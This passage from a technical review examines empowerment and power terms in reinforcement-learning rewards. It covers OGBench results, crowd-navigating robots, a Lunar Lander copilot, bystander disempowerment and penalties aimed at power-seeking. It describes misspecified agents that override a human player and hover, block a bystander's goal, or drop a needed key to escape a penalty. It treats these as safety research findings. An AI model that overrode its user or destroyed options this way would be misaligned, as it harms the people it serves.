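The tasks come from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with 85 recorded datasets for learning to reach goals without further practice. Garg and colleagues adapted it for agents that practise. Each task has a fixed starting state and a set of goals, with one goal chosen at random for each episode. The agent gets no signal until it reaches the goal.

Every agent, including the baselines, drew half of each training batch from recorded data, so the bonus had to help an agent that was already learning from the same recordings. The bonus also required no extra environment steps. This makes the comparison by step count fairer than in most pre-training experiments, although training the estimator took a million updates beforehand.

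The datasets vary in quality. Some contain long runs towards goals, some contain only short segments, some have heavy action noise, and one is close to a random walk. The table shows where adding the empowerment bonus to CRL sped up learning and improved performance.

| Task | Goals | Steps per episode | Bonus helped with | About equal with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant walks through a maze | 25 | 1,000 | Long runs, short segments | Near-random walks |
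| Point moves through a maze with teleporters | 41 | 1,000 | Short segments | Long runs |
| Ant pushes a ball to a goal | 8 | 500 | None | Long runs, short segments |
| Arm moves a cube | 30 | 200 | Long runs, noisy actions | None |

The bonus helped in five of the nine task-dataset pairs and matched CRL in the other four. Garg and colleagues give the results as success curves averaged over five seeds, with no table of success rates, so the size of the gains is hard to state. The shaded bands show one standard error, the same lenient standard as in the 2019 robot tests, which used twice as many seeds.

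The claim that the bonus never hurt also applies only to the best weight. For each pair, they tried β at 3, 10 and 30 and reported the best result, while plain CRL had nothing to tune. If they chose the weight using the same runs they reported, a bonus with no effect would look better than CRL by about 0.85 standard errors on average because it had three attempts. This could make a slightly harmful bonus look harmless, but it is probably too small to explain the clearer gains.

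The ablation of the weight covers two settings. In the ant maze with long runs, every weight beat CRL. For the cube with long runs, a weight of 10 did best, ahead of 30, and 3 was only slightly better than CRL. A likely reason for the difference is episode length. A trial counts as a success if the agent reaches the goal at any time during the episode, so an ant with 1,000 steps can make a long detour and still succeed, while an arm with 200 steps has little time to spare. The success rate would therefore not reflect most detours in the mazes, and Garg and colleagues do not report the length of successful routes.

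The best weight was 10 in six of the nine pairs and 30 in three. Since 30 was the largest value tried, the best weight for those three may be higher. The best weight differed between the two cube datasets even though the task was the same, presumably because each dataset produces its own estimator.

Surprisingly, the bonus made no difference in the ball task. The ant starts about three units behind the ball, and estimated empowerment peaks at the ball, so the bonus rewards going where the ant has to go first. Perhaps the agent had already learned from the recordings to walk to the ball. The bonus may also stop helping once the ant arrives, since every continuation then has the same maximum, and the hard part is pushing the ball to the right place.

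The method worked on the cube task even though empowerment falls during a lift. This result is expected if the bonus keeps the value of the grasp, but it does not prove that the bonus does, because all 30 goals lie on the table and the arm can push the cube instead of lifting it. A stacking task, which requires lifting, would be a better test.

The mazes also suit empowerment because the goals cover all the free cells, so a junction is a good place to be on average. As in the pre-training experiments, averaging over goals would hide a slowdown at the few goals near the ant's starting corner, where going to the junction wastes time.

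The other baselines were random network distillation (RND), whose novelty bonus was similarly tested at three weights, and SUPE. SUPE learns skills from the recordings, then trains a policy that picks a new skill every four steps (eight in the ball task), also with a novelty bonus. Adding the empowerment bonus to RND improved results on the cube, the ant maze and the teleporter maze, and adding it to SUPE sped up learning on the cube and the ant maze. Garg and colleagues do not claim that the empowerment bonus alone beats RND or SUPE. The gains from combining them suggest that the two kinds of bonus have different effects, with novelty leading the agent to places it has not seen and empowerment leading it to places from which it can reach many others.

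## Other agents' empowerment, and penalties on the agent's own

The bonuses described so far reward an agent for its own control. A designer can instead add someone else's empowerment to the task reward, so that a robot gets more reward when the people around it can move freely. Or the designer can subtract the agent's own empowerment, which penalizes the agent for having influence.

### A robot that leaves people room

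For a simulated robot that has to cross a crowd to reach a goal, van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020), in *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, propose the reward

$$r = 0.75\,\hat I_{\text{human}} + 0.25\,r_{\text{task}}.$$

The task reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.25 for a collision, with a smaller penalty for coming within 20 centimetres of someone. The other term estimates people's one-step empowerment over their surroundings. The method represents these surroundings as a map, centred on the person, of neighbours' positions and speeds. A robot that blocks someone should lower this estimate and so lose reward. The equation for training the value network adds the two terms without weights, so it is unclear whether the experiments weighted them 3 to 1 or 1 to 1.

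The crowd was five simulated people who followed ORCA, a collision-avoidance rule in which each party expects the other to do its share of the avoiding. One baseline used ORCA to steer the robot as well. Three others (CADRL, LSTM-RL and SARL) learned to navigate without an empowerment term. Another test made the robot invisible to the people, so they did not avoid it. The table gives averages over 500 scenarios, with times in seconds.

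| Robot | Reached goal | Collision rate | Robot's time | People's time | Robot's jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 99% | 0 | 12.3 | – | – |
| CADRL | 94% | 0.035 | 10.8 | – | – |
| LSTM-RL | 98% | 0.022 | 11.3 | – | – |
| SARL | 99% | 0.002 | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.77 |
| Human empowerment | 99% | 0.001 | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.51 |
| Invisible robot | – | – | 11.5 | 9.1 | 0.73 |

The empowerment robot reached its goal 0.3 seconds later than SARL, but people reached theirs 1.6 seconds sooner than with SARL. People took 9.1 seconds, the same as when they could not see the robot, so by this measure the robot hardly disturbed them. In one scene, it waited for people to pass and reached its goal at 10.5 seconds, by which time all five people had reached theirs. SARL arrived at 9.2 seconds, when only two of the five had reached their goals. The collision rates do not show a difference between the two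 methods, because 0.002 over 500 scenarios is a single collision. The robots also kept almost the same average distance from people (0.43 against 0.41).

Thirty volunteers then each controlled one person in a simulator, crossed paths with the robot and rated its social behaviour from 1 to 10. The empowerment robot scored highest. The reported test shows that ratings differed overall between the methods, but does not compare the empowerment robot with SARL directly.

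The robot receives the bonus at every step, so it could delay reaching its goal to keep collecting the bonus. At the published weights and a discount factor of 0.9, the break-even rule for a plain bonus implies that delay becomes worthwhile above only about 0.03 nats per step, if reaching the goal ends the episode. The robot still reached its goal. It may have learned to do so from the ORCA demonstrations that started its training, or the empowerment estimates may have been tiny, but van der Heiden and colleagues do not report their size.

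Rewarding an agent for its influence *over* others differs from rewarding it for increasing their empowerment. In 2018, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* rewarded agents for changing other agents' actions and called this bonus a social form of empowerment. Such a bonus can help a team coordinate, but a robot in a crowd could earn it by making people step aside.

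### A copilot that would not land

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) used the same sum in *AvE* to help people whose goal the agent doesn't know. In the game *Lunar Lander*, a player steers a craft to a landing site, and a copilot can override the player's inputs. The copilot was rewarded for landing at the site but saw only the craft's state and the player's last 20 inputs, not the site's location. Its bonus was a rough stand-in for empowerment, computed by simulating ten random trajectories from the current state and measuring how widely their end positions varied.

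In a study with 20 players, the average landing rate was 17% with a copilot trained on task reward alone and 33% with one that also received the bonus. Most players seem to have benefited from a slower and steadier craft. With simulated pilots, the rate rose from 8.5% to 30.7% for one that often pressed the wrong button, but fell from 38.4% to 37.3% for one that reacted late.

The best weight was 0.001, from a range of 0.00001 to 10. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Agents that keep their options open are known to leave tasks unfinished, but here the copilot kept the player from finishing. A bonus for human empowerment therefore doesn't guarantee that people can do what they want, particularly when they and the agent control the same craft.

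Du and colleagues also compared empowerment with inferring the person's goal, in a grid where an agent moves heavy blocks out of a person's way. With blocks on all four sides of the person, the empowerment objective always led to the person reaching the goal, in 4.8 steps on average. When the agent inferred the goal from two candidates that included the right one, the person also always reached it, in only 2.6 steps. When the candidates didn't include the right goal, success fell to 55%, because the agent sometimes put a block on top of the goal.

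### Whose empowerment counts

Several projects from 2025 and 2026 remove the task reward and train on human empowerment alone. Ellis, Myers and Tuyls (*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, 2025) trained a coding assistant this way and report that a simulated programmer's success rate averaged 192% higher than with a baseline trained on examples. Such an assistant has no task of its own to neglect, but it can still harm people other than its user.

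Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, measured how often helping a user disempowers a bystander, using 5 × 5 grids in which an assistant moved boxes. In 27% to 56% of layouts, depending on what it could do, an assistant trained only to raise the user's empowerment left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting assistant would have. In one case it stayed on the bystander's goal. Assistants that inferred the user's goal did as badly or worse, and one that could freeze the bystander disempowered them in 96% of layouts.

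Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective with equal weight raised that empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost it, and made no significant difference in the rest. It also significantly reduced the user's reward, a tradeoff similar to the crowd robot's extra 0.3 seconds.

An equal-weight sum has another weakness, because a large gain for one person can hide a total loss for another. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, combine people's power so that the least powerful matter most:

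$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

Here $I_h$ is person $h$'s power in bits, roughly the logarithm of how many goals they can reliably attain, and ξ sets how strongly inequality is penalized. At ξ = 1, the total is 2 bits for two people with 3 bits each, but just below zero if one has 6 bits and the other has none. A plain sum would be 6 bits in both cases. The paper deliberately includes no task reward and leaves experiments to a companion paper. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) describes how to train a robot on a similar aggregate of people's power, also without a task reward.

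### Subtracting the agent's own empowerment

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) suggests, among other ways to keep robots from causing damage that the task reward doesn't cover, penalising empowerment instead of rewarding it. The penalty is meant to work so that a cleaning robot would avoid taking a bucket of water into a room full of sensitive electronics, even if it did not plan to use the water there.

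They saw that this penalty would not quite work as stated. Empowerment measures how precisely an agent controls the world, which is a poor guide to how much damage it can do. A button that cuts the power to a million houses adds only one bit, while an onlooker who writes down everything the agent does raises its empowerment to the maximum. In the dead end on the dry floor, such an onlooker would raise it from 1 bit to 2.32, although the agent could do no more harm than before. The penalty could even cause damage, since an agent might destroy a vase to remove the option of breaking it later.

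Later proposals changed what the penalty measures. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) mentions minimising only the irreversible, "destructive" part of empowerment. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) considers penalising a loss of empowerment compared with a baseline, but finds that this misses some damage. For example, an agent that destroys a vase by putting it on a conveyor belt in place of some sushi may have as much empowerment as before. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) objects that empowerment can jump when the designer changes the horizon. For example, a switch that takes ten steps to reach and press adds nothing to empowerment until the horizon reaches ten steps.

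### Throwing away the key

Suppose a robot holds the only key to a door and has to fetch a parcel from behind it. Fetching the parcel takes 20 steps, earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The penalty is β times the robot's empowerment over the door, with a horizon long enough to reach it. This empowerment is 0.69 nats while the robot has the key, because it can leave the door open or shut, and zero without the key. The robot could drop the key down a nearby drain. At γ = 0.99, its plans have the following values.

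| Plan | Return at β = 0.05 | Return at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the parcel | 0.20 | −0.44 |
| Drop the key down the drain | −0.03 | −0.07 |
| Keep the key and wait | −3.47 | −6.93 |

The robot drops the key whenever β is above about 0.069. The threshold falls to 0.023 if the task takes 50 steps, because the robot is penalized for holding the key at every step until it finishes. An empowerment bonus can make an agent wait forever with its options open. Under the penalty, waiting with the key is always the worst plan, so the robot either hurries to finish or drops the key it needs to finish.

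A β below the threshold does not protect the robot while it is still learning. Until it first fetches the parcel, the penalty is the only signal it gets, and at any positive β that signal favours the drain. *RLVP* (2026), a paper about penalising specific bad actions, describes the same problem as an "inaction trap": when every attempt at the task fails, the easiest way to avoid penalties is to stop acting. *RLVP* recommends never optimising a penalty on its own and penalising only actions that a program can check.

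The loss can extend beyond a single key to tasks the agent has yet to receive. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) gives a lower bound on average reward in terms of effective empowerment, assuming that rewards are spread uniformly over states. Penalising empowerment lowers that bound. Potential-based shaping would avoid the damage because it leaves the best policy unchanged, but a penalty on influence is meant to change that policy.

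### Limiting what a teammate can spoil

*The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) tests a penalty on a different kind of power, that of teammates over an agent. Agent $j$'s power over agent $i$ in a state is the return that $i$ would lose if $j$ took the worst possible action for one step and then went back to its usual policy. Each agent maximises its task return minus λ times the sum of this power over the episode.

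This power is measured in units of reward and depends on the task and on everyone's policies, whereas empowerment is measured in bits and depends on neither. Penalising this power therefore avoids two of the objections to penalising empowerment, because it gives great weight to a button that could ruin everyone's reward and none to an onlooker with a notebook.

In their simplest game, an agent can play X, which earns 3 unless the opponent attacks and reduces it to 0, or Y, which always earns 2. The opponent has a power of 3 over an agent that plays X. Subtracting λ times that power makes X worth 3 − 3λ, so the agent prefers Y when λ is above 1/3.

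The larger tests used a simulated kitchen based on the game *Overcooked*. Two agents cook soups from three onions or three tomatoes. Each agent has a private pot, and both can use a closer, shared pot. They make nine soups if one of them uses the shared pot and eight if both use their private pots. But a teammate can spoil a soup in the shared pot by adding a wrong ingredient. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000.

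Li and Dennis compared two training methods. *Sample-based power regularisation* (SBPR) makes the teammate act adversarially at random steps with probability λ, and *power regularisation via intrinsic motivation* (PRIM) subtracts the estimated power from the reward at every step. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Kitchen | Method | Task reward | Power over agent 0 | Power over agent 1 |
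|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, λ = 0.25 | Task reward only | 104.9 | 217 | 204 |
| | SBPR | 94.2 | 118 | 71 |
| | PRIM | 94.4 | 86 | 77 |
| Explosive, λ = 0.0001 | Task reward only | 104.7 | 139,950 | 242,364 |
| | SBPR | 105.0 | 297,351 | 78,370 |
| | PRIM | 94.2 | 138 | 132 |

PRIM reduced task reward by about 10% in both kitchens. It reduced power by about 60% in the ordinary kitchen and by more than 99.9% in the explosive one. SBPR did not prevent the danger in the explosive kitchen. At λ = 0.0001, an adversarial step occurs in only about one in 95 episodes, so the agents rarely see what they should guard against. PRIM estimates the danger at every step, but it needs a simulator that can be reset to try the teammate's worst action.

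The agents could still earn reward under the penalty because they had another way to cook. With a large enough λ, though, they would have scored better by not cooking at all. An idle kitchen has a power of zero, because an agent that earns nothing has nothing for a teammate to spoil. Power adds up over all the steps at which a teammate could do harm, so the total can exceed the reward at stake, as it did for the agents trained on task reward alone. With PRIM's figures for agent 0, the private pots are worth 94.4 − 86λ, which is less than the zero from an idle kitchen once λ is above about 1.1.
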